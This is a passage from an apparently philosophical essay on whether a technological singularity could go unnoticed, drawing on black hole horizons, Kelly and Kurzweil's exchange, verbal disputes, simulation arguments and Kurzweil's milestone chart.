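If intelligence rose inside Hutter's simulated society while its members felt normal and outsiders saw only noise, a real change would have happened without anyone noticing. People who think a singularity could happen this way usually argue by comparison, citing the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without feeling anything, or the origin of language, which the first speakers presumably did not recognise as a major event. Hutter cites the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound.

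### Crossing the edge of a black hole

An event horizon is the boundary of a region from which nothing can ever escape. *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons* (2008) points out that this definition does not refer to any particular observer, which is why physicists sometimes call it an "absolute horizon". Observers who knew the full history of the universe would all draw it in the same place, however they were moving.

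The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has a mass of 4.3 million Suns, according to *Advances in Optical / Infrared Interferometry* (2023). In NASA's *Beyond the Brink*, a simulated plunge into a similar but non-rotating black hole, the horizon has a radius of 12.5 million kilometres. A person two metres tall could cross it feet first without discomfort, because the difference in gravity between her head and her feet would be about a ten-thousandth of the gravity we feel on Earth. (The horizon has to be large for this. A black hole of ten Suns would tear her apart well before she reached it.)

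She would still be doomed. Lewis and Kwan (2007) show in *No Way Back* that after crossing the horizon, a traveller has at most π times *GM/c³* of her own time left, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the black hole and *c* the speed of light. For a black hole of 4.3 million Suns, that is about 66 seconds. Someone who falls from rest far away gets only 4/3 times *GM/c³*, or 28 seconds, and someone who starts from rest at one and a half times the horizon's radius gets 38. Firing a rocket can add time, but firing it for too long reduces the time again. No astronaut will reach the 66-second limit because, as *Prolonging The Inevitable* (2024) notes, none who crosses the horizon will be on the free-fall path that lasts that long. A distant watcher never sees her cross, because she seems to slow down and fade just outside the horizon.

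The crossing has a definite place, a definite time on the traveller's watch and a fatal consequence, yet she feels nothing and the observer never sees it. This makes it a good physical example of an objective event that nobody experiences. But the crossing is a point of no return, not the singularity, which lies at the centre of the black hole. She could not overlook her approach to the singularity, because in roughly the last tenth of a second the stretching would exceed ten times Earth's gravity.

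Hutter makes a similar distinction for technology. He suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable, because politics can rarely resist technology and market forces for long, although people usually regard the first superintelligences as the point of no return. He compares our situation to a spaceship near an event horizon that could escape in principle but lacks the engine power. On this view, people might not notice when they lose their last chance to prevent a singularity, even if the singularity itself is obvious when it comes later.

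### A boundary that depends on the future

The definition of an event horizon refers to the whole of the future, because it says that nothing can *ever* escape. *Physical observability of horizons* (Visser, 2014) describes a laboratory inside a huge hollow shell of dust. A uniform shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, so every experiment in the laboratory gives the same results as in empty space. The shell then collapses and forms a black hole just as the experiments end. If the shell is massive enough, the event horizon will have surrounded the laboratory the whole time, and no experiment there could have detected it. For a small laboratory that runs for an hour, the shell would need the mass of about 365 million Suns.

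While the staff are working, the shell could still be blown apart, and then there would never have been a horizon, so they are not careless for failing to notice one. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) quotes the remark that the horizon's location today depends on what somebody throws into the black hole tomorrow.

Some claims about history are true only because of what happens later. Suppose we define the start of a singularity as the year in which growth began to speed up *and never slowed down again*. Nobody alive in that year could identify it, however perceptive they were, because the answer would depend on whether growth slowed in the following decades. Better instruments would not help them, though they would help people who had overlooked something in front of them.

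Visser also qualifies the claim that a falling traveller notices nothing. No measurement at a single point can reveal any kind of horizon, but if the black hole never changes, a laboratory of finite size can locate the horizon by measuring the tides and the angle at which vertical lines converge. For black holes that do change, physicists increasingly use "quasi-local" horizons, which depend only on the geometry nearby. *Quasi-Local Black Hole Horizons* (2025) describes this as a shift by the whole research community over two decades. Someone who defines a technological singularity by a growth rate or test score that people can measure now is making a similar choice, with the similar drawback that the quantity can rise for a while and then fall back.

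### A horizon that only one observer has

Some horizons are relative, such as the one the science fiction writer Greg Egan describes in *The Rindler Horizon*. In his example, a spaceship in empty space accelerates forever at a rate that gives its passengers their normal weight. It never reaches the speed of light, but a flash of light emitted about a light year behind it at the right moment never catches up. No signal from beyond that flash will ever reach the passengers, so for them everything there lies behind a horizon.

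Suppose Adam steps off the ship and Eve stays aboard. After about a year by his own watch, he passes behind the horizon. There is nothing there for him to find. Eve never sees him cross, and her way of assigning times to distant events gives no time for the crossing. Yet it matters to her, since any message she sends after about eight months will reach him too late for him to answer. She can get rid of the horizon by switching off the engine. Egan calls its persistence "a matter of choice, not physical law".

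Kurzweil prefers the absolute kind of horizon. In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he says the "singularity" in human history refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Densities at the horizon are finite, he writes, but large enough to make it difficult to see past the horizon. We can still use our intelligence to infer what lies inside, and he thinks we can similarly make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

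The physics here is partly wrong. The density at an event horizon can be zero, and in Visser's example part of the horizon lies in empty, flat space. A horizon hides things because of the paths light can take, not because something dense is in the way. But Kurzweil is right that a horizon, though it blocks signals, doesn't prevent inference. The figure of 66 seconds is a prediction about a region from which no signal will ever reach us. Forecasters never receive signals from the future anyway, so something else must limit them, such as missing data, a poor theory or too little intelligence.

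A limit of that sort is closer to Eve's horizon than to a black hole's, because it depends on who is predicting. In Yudkowsky's event-horizon school, the people who cannot foresee the future are those less intelligent than the new minds. The new minds would not face this limit, and neither would a human who became one of them. The comparison is imperfect because Eve can stop her engine whenever she likes, whereas nobody can simply decide to be more intelligent. Some limits may also hold for every predictor. For example, nobody can forecast next year's weather day by day, and even a far better mind might fail. But such limits already exist, so they cannot mark the arrival of anything new.

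*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post that also uses "event horizon" instead of "singularity", adds that the horizon always appears further down to someone falling in. This resembles Lorrey's idea that people who improve along with their technology never reach the singularity they expect. But the person falling in does cross the horizon, at a definite time on their own watch, whatever they see.

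Hutter remarks that a speed explosion reverses the black hole case. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon at a definite time on their own watch, but a distant observer never sees the crossing. In a speed explosion, outsiders reach the limit date on their calendar. The date never comes on the insiders' clocks, so they are not overlooking it. The black hole is therefore a poor model for the insiders, although it is the example people most often use to explain why they might feel nothing.

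### Whether people can notice a change from inside it

Kelly's Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which Kurzweil was answering, partly concerns Kurzweil's charts, but Kelly thought its argument about perception was the most important. He holds that people can see a shift to a new level of organization only after they have reached it. He imagines that the growth of a mind would appear to one of its neurons as a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons, with no disruption. Language, he says, was "a singularity of sorts", and so was writing, but the people who acquired them did not perceive the change.

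Kelly illustrates this with a friend's story about cavemen around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One excitedly announces that they are all talking, with words. The others ask what he means, whether he has finished with his bone, and whether he has been drinking again. Kelly says this conversation could never have happened.

The excited caveman is right that he has noticed language, and he needed language to say so. It does seem impossible for a creature with no words to remark on the lack of them. But Kelly's argument doesn't explain why people couldn't notice language once they had enough words to talk about it, which might happen in the middle of the transition. The neuron comparison is also weak, because a neuron perceives nothing at all, while people can keep records and compare their lives with their grandparents'.

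Nobody knows what the first speakers noticed, because they left no record of it. Speech leaves no fossils, and estimates of its age range from under 100,000 years to more than a million, depending partly on what counts as language. Researchers also disagree about whether it developed gradually or fairly suddenly. Kelly's version is plausible, since every child learns to talk from people who talk in nearly the same way, so no generation need have noticed a break. But it is a guess, and it cannot support a general rule about transitions.

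A language that arose recently provides better evidence. From the late 1970s, deaf children at new schools in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, created their own sign language, and younger pupils then made its grammar richer. Their teachers saw that the children were communicating but could not follow them, and in 1986 the government asked an American linguist to investigate. The teachers therefore noticed the language while it was still taking shape, even if, as Kelly could reply, they knew what they were looking at because they already had a language. Their surprise doesn't show whether the children noticed too.

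People have commented on other large changes while they were happening. Plato wrote about the danger that writing would weaken memory when most Greeks still could not read. Hutter traces dreams of self-amplifying technology to an 1847 article inspired by the mechanical calculator. When the United States announced the atomic bomb in August 1945, newspaper readers knew by the next day that war had changed.

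Kurzweil gives a less dramatic example. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled each year from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million computers to 80 million and changed the world far more. Most people noticed only this later growth. But those few thousand scientists were insiders who had been watching all along, which is the opposite of what Kelly's rule predicts.

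Even Kelly's essay begins by saying that we seem to be experiencing "a singularity-like event" with computers and the web. He could answer that people notice the speed but miss the change of level. He does predict that things will speed up, and that this will only hide a deeper change in "the rules of the game". But this answer makes his claim very hard to test, because whenever people notice a change, he can say that it was not the deeper one.

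When Kelly described his idea to Esther Dyson, a technology investor, she compared it to waking up. While you are dreaming, you are unaware that you could wake, but afterward you understand what happened. Everyone can check this example, unlike the origin of language, but it is weaker than Kelly needs. Some people know during a dream that they are dreaming, and the rest find out within moments of waking. Kelly expects a much longer delay, in which people slowly realize that they have had new tools "for a while". We can't infer from the comparison whether recognition would take seconds or decades.

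Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later with a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion", which will always seem about to happen even if the shift has already taken place. If the shift has taken place, it was real, and the only illusion is that it still lies ahead. That is a weaker claim than calling the singularity itself an illusion, and Kelly's examples support it reasonably well. They suggest that an enormous gain in ability, such as language, may well have gone unnoticed, but they do not show that such a gain has to go unnoticed.

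### The tree that nobody hears

At the end of his paper, Hutter returns to his question about an explosion that nobody experiences and compares it to the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to listen.

Yudkowsky uses the same tree to show how people end up arguing about words. In *Disputing Definitions*, Albert says that the tree makes a sound because it sends vibrations through the air, which a microphone would record. Barry says that it doesn't, because nobody hears anything. Each finds a dictionary definition that supports him. They agree about practically everything that happens in the forest, but neither feels that they agree. Yudkowsky suggests that they stop saying "sound" and talk about vibrations or hearing instead, or invent a word for each, such as "alberzle" for the vibrations and "bargulum" for the experience. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*,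 he notes that both narrower questions then have obvious answers.

This works well for the version of Hutter's society in which everything speeds up together. The inhabitants think more thoughts per day on Earth but are no more intelligent. The only remaining question is whether the word "explosion" covers that kind of change.

The comparison with a tree falling unheard in a forest works less well when outsiders see only noise. Nobody doubts that the tree makes vibrations, because every tree that has fallen within earshot has made them. No one has ever observed an intelligence explosion, so outsiders have no comparable experience to rely on. They do not know whether intelligence has risen at all, and inventing new words will not help them find out. They would need a way to test the insiders, or a theory good enough to predict what the machines inside are doing.

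Hutter suggests clarifying what intelligence is, but he also shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that chess programs steadily approach perfect play, and that we score them from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfection. The score climbs towards 1 without exploding. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the new score goes to infinity on the date when the old one reaches 1, although the programs play the same games. Hutter thinks the first scale is more plausible and doubts that a real explosion would accompany the infinite score. Someone who used only the second scale could announce a singularity in chess without having discovered anything new about the programs.

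### Dropping the word

Chalmers gives a more careful test in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To test for this, they stop using the word and look for a part of their disagreement they can still state. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise it was probably verbal, unless the word is so basic that nobody can restate the question without it. Chalmers adds that whether a dispute over a question is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on.

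For disputes of the form "What is X?", he recommends giving each side's definition its own label. Let "singularity A" be the arrival of superhuman intelligence and "singularity B" be change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge means something close to A and Kurzweil something close to B, but both expect A and B to occur, and both think that progress cannot keep accelerating indefinitely unless minds greater than ours take over the work. They differ about dates and details. On whether a singularity requires superhuman intelligence, they seem to differ little except that Vinge includes such intelligence in the definition, while Kurzweil predicts it.

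Kurzweil ends his reply to Kelly by agreeing that the singularity "is not a discrete event" and that growth is smooth. But they still disagree about whether people will notice the change. Kelly expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary and continuous, while Kurzweil expects explosive change.

Kelly and Kurzweil also disagree about whether human minds can start the process. Kelly points out that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. He imagines one type of mind that could not copy itself, another that could copy itself but not build a better mind, and another that could build a better mind able to build a still better one. He says people assume that human minds are the last type, but nobody has shown it. Kurzweil replies that chimpanzees lack the brain and the thumb needed for technology, whereas people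 have already begun to model parts of the human brain. This disagreement does not depend on what "singularity" means.

Hanson and Vinge would also still disagree without the word "singularity", because their dispute is about how much further human-level minds could take progress. It would still be unclear how anyone could tell that a system had become more intelligent if no human could follow its work, and that question will matter to people who have never heard of Vinge.

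Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Chalmers warns that some words matter anyway, because a law or a contract depends on them or because they carry strong associations. "Singularity" has such associations. Kelly compares the hope attached to it with the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven. If governments signed a treaty to stop certain research before a singularity, the word's definition would also have practical consequences. Inspectors would need a definition they could apply on the day, so they couldn't use one that depended on the next fifty years, as an event horizon depends on the future.

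## Progress that only seems fast: slowed watchers and staged worlds

People could also experience astronomical progress in a world that had not sped up at all, if somebody slowed their minds down or staged the progress for them. These thought experiments are useful because they hold the real rate of progress fixed and change only what one person sees of it.

### A slowed mind, a traveller and a sleeper

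Suppose someone's mind runs at a thousandth of its normal speed while everything around it carries on as usual. To that person, a century seems to last a little over five weeks. If the slowing had begun on the first day of 1900, the Wright brothers would have flown on the watcher's second day, and astronauts landed on the Moon 24 days later.

Hutter notes that speeding up only a mind's surroundings "has the same effect as slowing down the agent", so the watcher could not tell from the feeling alone which had happened. The watcher could tell by checking things that inventors do not control. To a mind slowed a thousandfold, the Sun would seem to rise every 86 seconds, and a dropped cup would hit the floor before anyone saw it fall. If invention itself had become a thousand times faster, the Sun would still rise once a day, with far more inventions between sunrises. In his reply to Hutter, Chalmers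 similarly expected even a sped-up virtual world to contain some unaccelerated processes that its inhabitants could compare with the rest.

Slowing a watcher's mind by a constant factor makes progress look fast, but not like a runaway. For that, the mind would have to keep slowing down. If the first decade takes ten subjective years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on, then the world's whole future, however long, fits into twenty subjective years. Even if inventors made exactly one discovery a year forever, this watcher would see infinitely many discoveries in those twenty years. The arithmetic is the same as in the speed explosion, except that the mind's speed halves instead of doubling.

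Slowed watchers also complicate Chalmers's claim about speed. He argues that faster minds and more of them might come very close to superintelligence even if their software had stopped improving. His example is a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. But a mind slowed about 158 million times would have seen the actual project finish in a second, even though the physicists at Los Alamos worked at human speed. Chalmers's being differs from them because it would outpace everyone who runs at normal speed, not just a slowed watcher.

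Relativity allows a milder version that needs no tampering with the brain. Imagine an astronaut who returns to Earth at 0.995 of the speed of light, watching home through a telescope. Earth sends out a flash of light once a year. By Earth's clocks, the ship and the light are rushing towards each other, so the ship meets a new flash every 1/(1 + 0.995) years, or about every six months. Clocks on the ship also run slow, by a factor of √(1 − 0.995²), which is about a tenth. Writing β for the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the time between flashes on board, in years, is

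√(1 − β²)/(1 + β) = √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

At β = 0.995 this comes to 0.05 years, or about 18 days. Events at home therefore seem to run at 20 times their normal speed. This factor of 20 is the Doppler factor, which also multiplies the frequency of every radio signal from home.

If each leg of the journey takes 50 years by Earth's clocks and five by the astronaut's, everything at home seems 20 times too slow on the way out. She sees three months of news on the outward leg and the other 99 years and nine months on the way back, so the apparent pace of history jumps by a factor of almost 400 when the ship turns round. If she didn't allow for this effect, she might conclude that progress on Earth had suddenly accelerated. She could correct the mistake by counting inventions against a clock on Earth, which would seem to speed up by the same factor. The difference in ageing would still be real,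 since she would come home only ten years older after a century had passed on Earth.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) gives an extreme example. Its characters can seal themselves inside "bobbles", spherical fields in which time stops, and come out in the distant future. A small group emerges to find the Earth empty, because everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century while the group was in stasis. Some of the survivors believe that humanity outgrew its old form, and others suspect an attack.

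Someone who sleeps through a century can compare technology before and after, but can't tell how fast it progressed in between. If it is a thousand times more capable when the sleeper wakes, it may have doubled once a decade, or it may equally have stood still for 99 years and doubled ten times in the last one. Vinge's survivors have better evidence because they left at different dates, and those who left later own better equipment. Arranged by date of departure, the equipment records technological progress up to the last departure, and could show that progress was accelerating by then. What happened next remains unknown, since an empty planet is consistent with both transcendence and extinction. Unlike the slowed watcher, though, the survivors may be right that something extraordinary happened.

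### Definitions that depend on the watcher

Most definitions require more than an impression of speed, so under them nobody causes a singularity by slowing down, travelling or sleeping. Others are less strict about whose experience counts. Hutter's definition requires infinite change in finite time, and the ever-slowing watcher sees this in a finite time as the watcher measures it. Hutter seems to have clock time in mind, though, since he describes computing power growing without limit "in finite real time". If a singularity is a prediction horizon, the point beyond which someone can no longer follow or foresee events, the slowed watcher reaches it as soon as the slowing starts. If a mind only needs to run faster than ours to have Vinge's "weak superhumanity", everybody in the street has it relative to the slowed watcher.

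Under such a definition, a person could start a singularity by taking a drug that slows the brain and end it by taking the antidote. Two people in the same room could disagree about whether one was under way and both be right. Like "the bank is on the left", the statement "the singularity has begun" would be incomplete without specifying an observer.

Relative speed matters a great deal to whoever is left behind, so a singularity defined by it wouldn't be meaningless. A slowed investor would lose money to ordinary traders for the same reason that ordinary traders would lose money to fast emulations. But a doctor could solve the slowed investor's problem, while medical treatment wouldn't help if the machines had really sped up. A simple repair is to specify the observer, for example as an unaided human thinking at normal speed on Earth. This excludes the cases of the slowed watcher, the astronaut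 and the sleeper but still includes a society of fast emulations. Kurzweil does something close to this when he says that the break will appear to people who have not enhanced themselves.

### A show of discoveries

Unlike a slowed watcher, someone in a staged world may see discoveries that nobody has made. For example, a person living in a virtual environment could watch centuries of progress there, from fusion power to a cure for ageing to ships that reach the stars.

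Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, describes the technology that such a stage would need. In a "complete" simulation, machines generate every part of a person's experience. In a "partial" one, the person might keep their own mind and receive only a virtual environment, or keep the real environment and receive someone else's memories. Dainton imagines brain implants that let people lie on a couch and believe they are experienced pilots, because false memories have temporarily replaced their own. With implants like these, an inhabitant could wake up remembering the centuries without having lived through them.

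The same experience could have different causes. The designers might have scripted virtual colleagues to announce one breakthrough after another, in which case nobody discovers anything. Or the environment might contain a simulated society whose members really work on problems. Hutter doubts that even an inventive society of this kind could discover new physics. If its members knew the computations that run their world, they would already have its theory of everything. They could still discover new mathematics, since a proof that is valid inside the simulation is also valid outside it.

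The best-known staged world in philosophy is the experience machine in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thought people would have good reasons not to plug in for life. They want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them, and the machine would confine them to a reality no deeper than people can construct. One of his examples is the experience of writing a great novel. The machine could give a user the feeling of having written one without any novel existing, but if the user can turn to any page and the writing is really good, somebody or something must have composed it.

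The inhabitant of a staged world could use this reasoning to test the virtual scientists by writing down a 600-digit number and asking for its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size. A script cannot contain the answer to a question its writers did not foresee. If the show kept producing right answers, it would seem to need real problem-solving somewhere.

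The designers could get around the test in several ways. They could steer the inhabitant towards questions they can already answer, as a magician forces a card. If the inhabitant rolled dice to choose the digits, the dice would be virtual too, so the designers could multiply two primes and make the dice produce the result. They could also tamper with the inhabitant's checking. Many people have dreamed of a brilliant idea that turned out to be nonsense in the morning, and a machine might produce that feeling of certainty on demand. In the experimental sciences, the designers wouldn't need to touch the inhabitant's brain, because they could set the simulation's rules so that a virtual drug cures virtual patients.

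Suppose none of this happens, and the inhabitant makes up the problems without prompting, reasons normally and repeatedly gets right answers. Then the argument works, and something has solved the problems, but the solver need not be superhuman or even quick. The designers could pause the inhabitant between two thoughts, give the question to ordinary mathematicians and restart the inhabitant thirty years later with the answer. To the inhabitant, a genius would seem to have answered instantly. So the test can reveal problem-solving, but not superhuman intelligence or acceleration, unless the inhabitant also has a trustworthy outside clock.

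Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, makes a related argument about memories. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had imagined a simulation of one city, with a false screen at its edge and residents who return from their travels with false memories. Chalmers replied, "Even fake memories have to be generated somehow." A detailed memory of San Francisco requires a detailed model of San Francisco, and a video call to California requires someone at the other end. A small simulation therefore tends to grow into a large one. Staging a convincing century of science would likewise require failed experiments, old journals and colleagues who could answer awkward questions.

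But designers can copy the detail this argument relies on. They could show the real history of physics since 1600, with every notebook and quarrel in place, to someone who had forgotten it, and the show would contain no new discoveries. Chalmers also accepts that we may be unable to rule out "tiny simulations", which might end as soon as their inhabitant started to investigate anything. The staged singularity needing the least computation would be a tiny simulation that lasted a few seconds and contained only a vague memory of amazing progress.

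### Whether virtual discoveries are real

Chalmers holds that "virtual reality is genuine reality" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2023). On this view, the tables and chairs in a simulation exist, but its inhabitants should revise their theory of what tables and chairs are ultimately made of. Chalmers argues that if we live in a perfect simulation, most of our beliefs are true and our lives can be roughly as good as lives outside it.

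Chalmers's view doesn't imply that a staged singularity is a real one. If he is right, a virtual telescope is a real object made of data, and it really turns towards a virtual star. But to discover anything with it, some process has to find out what nobody knew before, and no process in a scripted show does that. Chalmers also limits his claim to perfect simulations. A staged singularity is designed to deceive its inhabitant, and he accepts that people in smaller or deceptive simulations might be wrong about a good deal.

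Chalmers's view gives more support to a simulated society that does its own research. Its discoveries would be real even though the scientists were software. Dainton objected that a simulation might not contain real space, because that would require the computer's processes to have the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers calls this the best way to resist his argument. He replies that we still accept that space exists, even though relativity and quantum mechanics have cast doubt on our intuitive notion of it. We identify space with whatever plays its role in our theories and our experience, and something in a simulation can play that role too. The dispute affects only some achievements. If Dainton is right, a virtual starship has not travelled through space, but any theorem its crew proved is still valid.

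Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, raised a more practical objection, which Awret (2012) summarised in *Introduction* for the journal symposium on Chalmers's original paper. Heylighen regards a brain as inseparable from its surroundings, so he expects an AI confined to a virtual environment to lose much of its ability. He also doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Chalmers answers that designers can give an AI a body and a culture, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might make an intelligence explosion level off, but the only reason he gave was that values need a rich environment. Chalmers replies that an AI with a rich environment would not have that problem.

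This is a good answer to the claim that a virtual mind could not be intelligent, but a weaker one for a mind that is supposed to make discoveries about the outside world. Designers can simulate only the laws they know or can guess. A simulated experiment may still surprise them, because the consequences of known laws are often hard to work out, but it cannot show them that the laws are wrong. An AI confined to a faithful simulation of physics as understood in 1890 would never discover radioactivity, however intelligent it became. The confinement matters much less for mathematics and software.

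### Whether we already live in a simulation

Prinz (2012), another contributor to the symposium, used Bostrom's simulation argument to claim that if a singularity is likely at all, it has probably already happened. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the argument is meant to show that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations almost never simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz reasoned that a singularity would lead to many more simulated beings than unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves, and the beings who made us are superintelligent.

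If Prinz is right, superhuman intelligence exists, our world has progressed at the rate our records show, and nobody here has noticed anything. Vinge would presumably have to say that the singularity has already happened. This would be almost the reverse of the staged show, in which the inhabitant sees a singularity that never happened.

It is doubtful, however, that simulations imply superintelligence. Dainton shows that people no more intelligent than we are might create enormous numbers of simulated lives. He supposes that our descendants use brain implants or drugs to spend a day in the past, for history lessons or for fun. The six billion people alive in 2002 lived through about two trillion days that year. If ten thousand future generations of ten billion people each made one such visit to 2002, they would live through a hundred trillion simulated days, about fifty for every original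 one. This would require advanced neuroscience and a long future, but no superhuman mind. It also doesn't depend on whether software can be conscious, since the visitors have ordinary brains. Awret reports that Dainton's later paper *On Singularities and Simulations* (2012) again finds it more probable than it seems that we live in a virtual world.

Philosophers differ widely about how likely it is that we live in a simulation. Schwitzgebel, in *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the probability at 0.1% to 1%, and quotes Chalmers's figure of at least 25% or so. One main disagreement is about consciousness. Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons, which a computer would represent but not have. Chalmers replies that a computer has real dynamics of its own, and that the pattern may be what matters. He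 adds that even a sceptic should give some credence to conscious simulations being possible and to somebody making many of them. If each has a 10% chance and the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

Prinz's argument also starts from evidence within our world that a singularity is likely. In *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computing while doubting our evidence about what we are. Chalmers's realism partly answers this objection, because it allows the inhabitants of a simulation to have true beliefs about their own computers. But Prinz needs a conclusion about our creators' computers, which might work quite differently.

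If we did build the machines and run the simulations, we would have to adjust the odds again. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a 2021 paper by Teru Thomas notes that most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own, so learning that a laboratory is running billions of them could make it less likely that you are in one. Suppose that one real civilization runs a billion simulated ones, and only one in a thousand of these goes on to run its own. A civilization that has not yet reached that point should put the odds of being simulated at a billion to one. After it runs its own simulations, the odds fall to a million to one, which is still overwhelming. But if simulated civilizations could never run simulations, anyone whose civilization ran them would know that they were real.

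Prinz also predicts that if our makers are superintelligent, they will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them, so our own singularity will never arrive. Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument and doesn't deny that we may be simulated, but he rejects Prinz's prediction. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, as scientists do now, leaving them "to run overnight" and collecting statistics at the end, with nobody watching most of them. He thinks the main danger to the makers is leakage, in which simulated minds influence the outside world through the people who observe them. An unobserved simulation would therefore pose little threat, and he concludes that our future would be safe if we were in one.

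The reply removes one reason for destroying us, but a simulation that runs overnight presumably still ends in the morning. Schwitzgebel has a similar worry, and argues that simulated people should seriously doubt whether their world will last until the next day. Chalmers could answer that one night in the laboratory might contain billions of our years, but that would reassure us only if we knew how much of the night had already passed.

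## Kurzweil's chart of milestones

A chart alone can give people an impression of runaway progress. The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", which Kurzweil printed early in *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, and they fall close to a straight line. In September 2005 Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line by about thirty years and found that world-changing inventions should already be arriving once a week. Early in 2006 Kelly used Drum's version to argue that the singularity has looked near at every moment in history. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in a reply that May.

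### How the chart works

Each point on the chart is an event, such as the first mammals, the start of agriculture or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis gives the event's age in years, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The line runs from the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. Kurzweil takes this to show continual acceleration, in which biological evolution leads directly into human technology.

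Kurzweil says that the line does not depend on his choice of events. To support this, he plots fifteen lists of milestones together, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They form a thicker line with the same slope. But the lists are not all independent. Two are by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, and Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already drawn on thirteen sets of milestones from other people. Modis also merged overlapping events into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil plots separately.

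Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, list 27 of these with their ages, which makes it possible to check the line by arithmetic. (They describe the ages as years before 2020. That would put the discovery of DNA's structure in about 1970, so Modis probably counted from 2000.) Agriculture is 11,000 years old on the list, and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, came 6,093 years later, so the gap is 55% of the age. The other gaps range from 34% to 90% of the age of the milestone that begins them, and most are near half. The rule therefore holds roughly from the formation of the Milky Way to the transistor:

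*gap ≈ k × age*, with *k* about 1/2.

If *k* is exactly 1/2, each milestone is half as old as the one before. The ages run 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and so on, with infinitely many milestones before the age reaches zero. An age of zero means the day someone drew the chart, so the line, taken literally, puts the singularity on that day, whenever it happens to be.

### Drum's extension

Drum found the trends in hardware and software hard to dispute and thought that genuinely intelligent machines would come, but he complained that Kurzweil's chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the book appeared. When he extended it to the previous month, the line implied a major invention every week or so, and he asked why the singularity was not imminent instead of forty years away.

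The accusation of cheating is a little unfair, because nobody can plot an event until the next one has happened. Kurzweil lists nothing after the Web, so the Web has no point of its own on the chart. The missing point is still informative, because by 2005 the Web was about 15 years old and had no successor on the list. The gap after it was already longer than the 14 years before it.

In an email that Drum published, Kurzweil replied that a chart with logarithmic time cannot run into the future. The axis passes ten years ago, one year ago and a tenth of a year ago, but it never reaches today, however far someone extends it. Drum's figure of a week depended on where he stopped extending the line. If he had continued to the previous minute, the same line would have predicted a great invention every thirty seconds.

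Kurzweil told both critics that a valid extrapolation should plot the growing quantity on a logarithmic scale against calendar time on a linear scale, and that the forecaster should check that nothing will stop the growth within the forecast period. He pointed to another chart in his book, which shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone. He wrote that the milestone chart was meant only to show that acceleration had taken place.

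He is right about the extension, but if nobody may extend the chart, it gives no date and so isn't a countdown to anything, despite its title. The chart also doesn't support the rate in his forecasts, where the pace of major change doubles every decade. About seventy years passed between the telephone and the computer, and 14 between the personal computer and the Web. That is a fivefold rise in pace over roughly a century, whereas doubling every decade would have produced a thousandfold rise. Kurzweil could reply that doubling times used to be longer, because he believes the growth rate itself grows. Even so, the chart's last few points should show some sign of the faster doubling, and they don't.

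### Kelly's travelling mirage

Kelly's essay in The Technium makes two mathematical claims, one about ordinary graphs of exponential growth and one about charts like Kurzweil's. The claim about exponential growth is correct, for the same reason that the "knee of the curve" moves whenever somebody redraws the graph. Suppose that a quantity *y* doubles every *d* years:

*y(t) = 2^(t/d)*, so *y(t + s) = 2^(s/d) × y(t)*.

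Moving forward by *s* years multiplies every value by the same number, so rescaling the vertical axis by that number restores the original picture.

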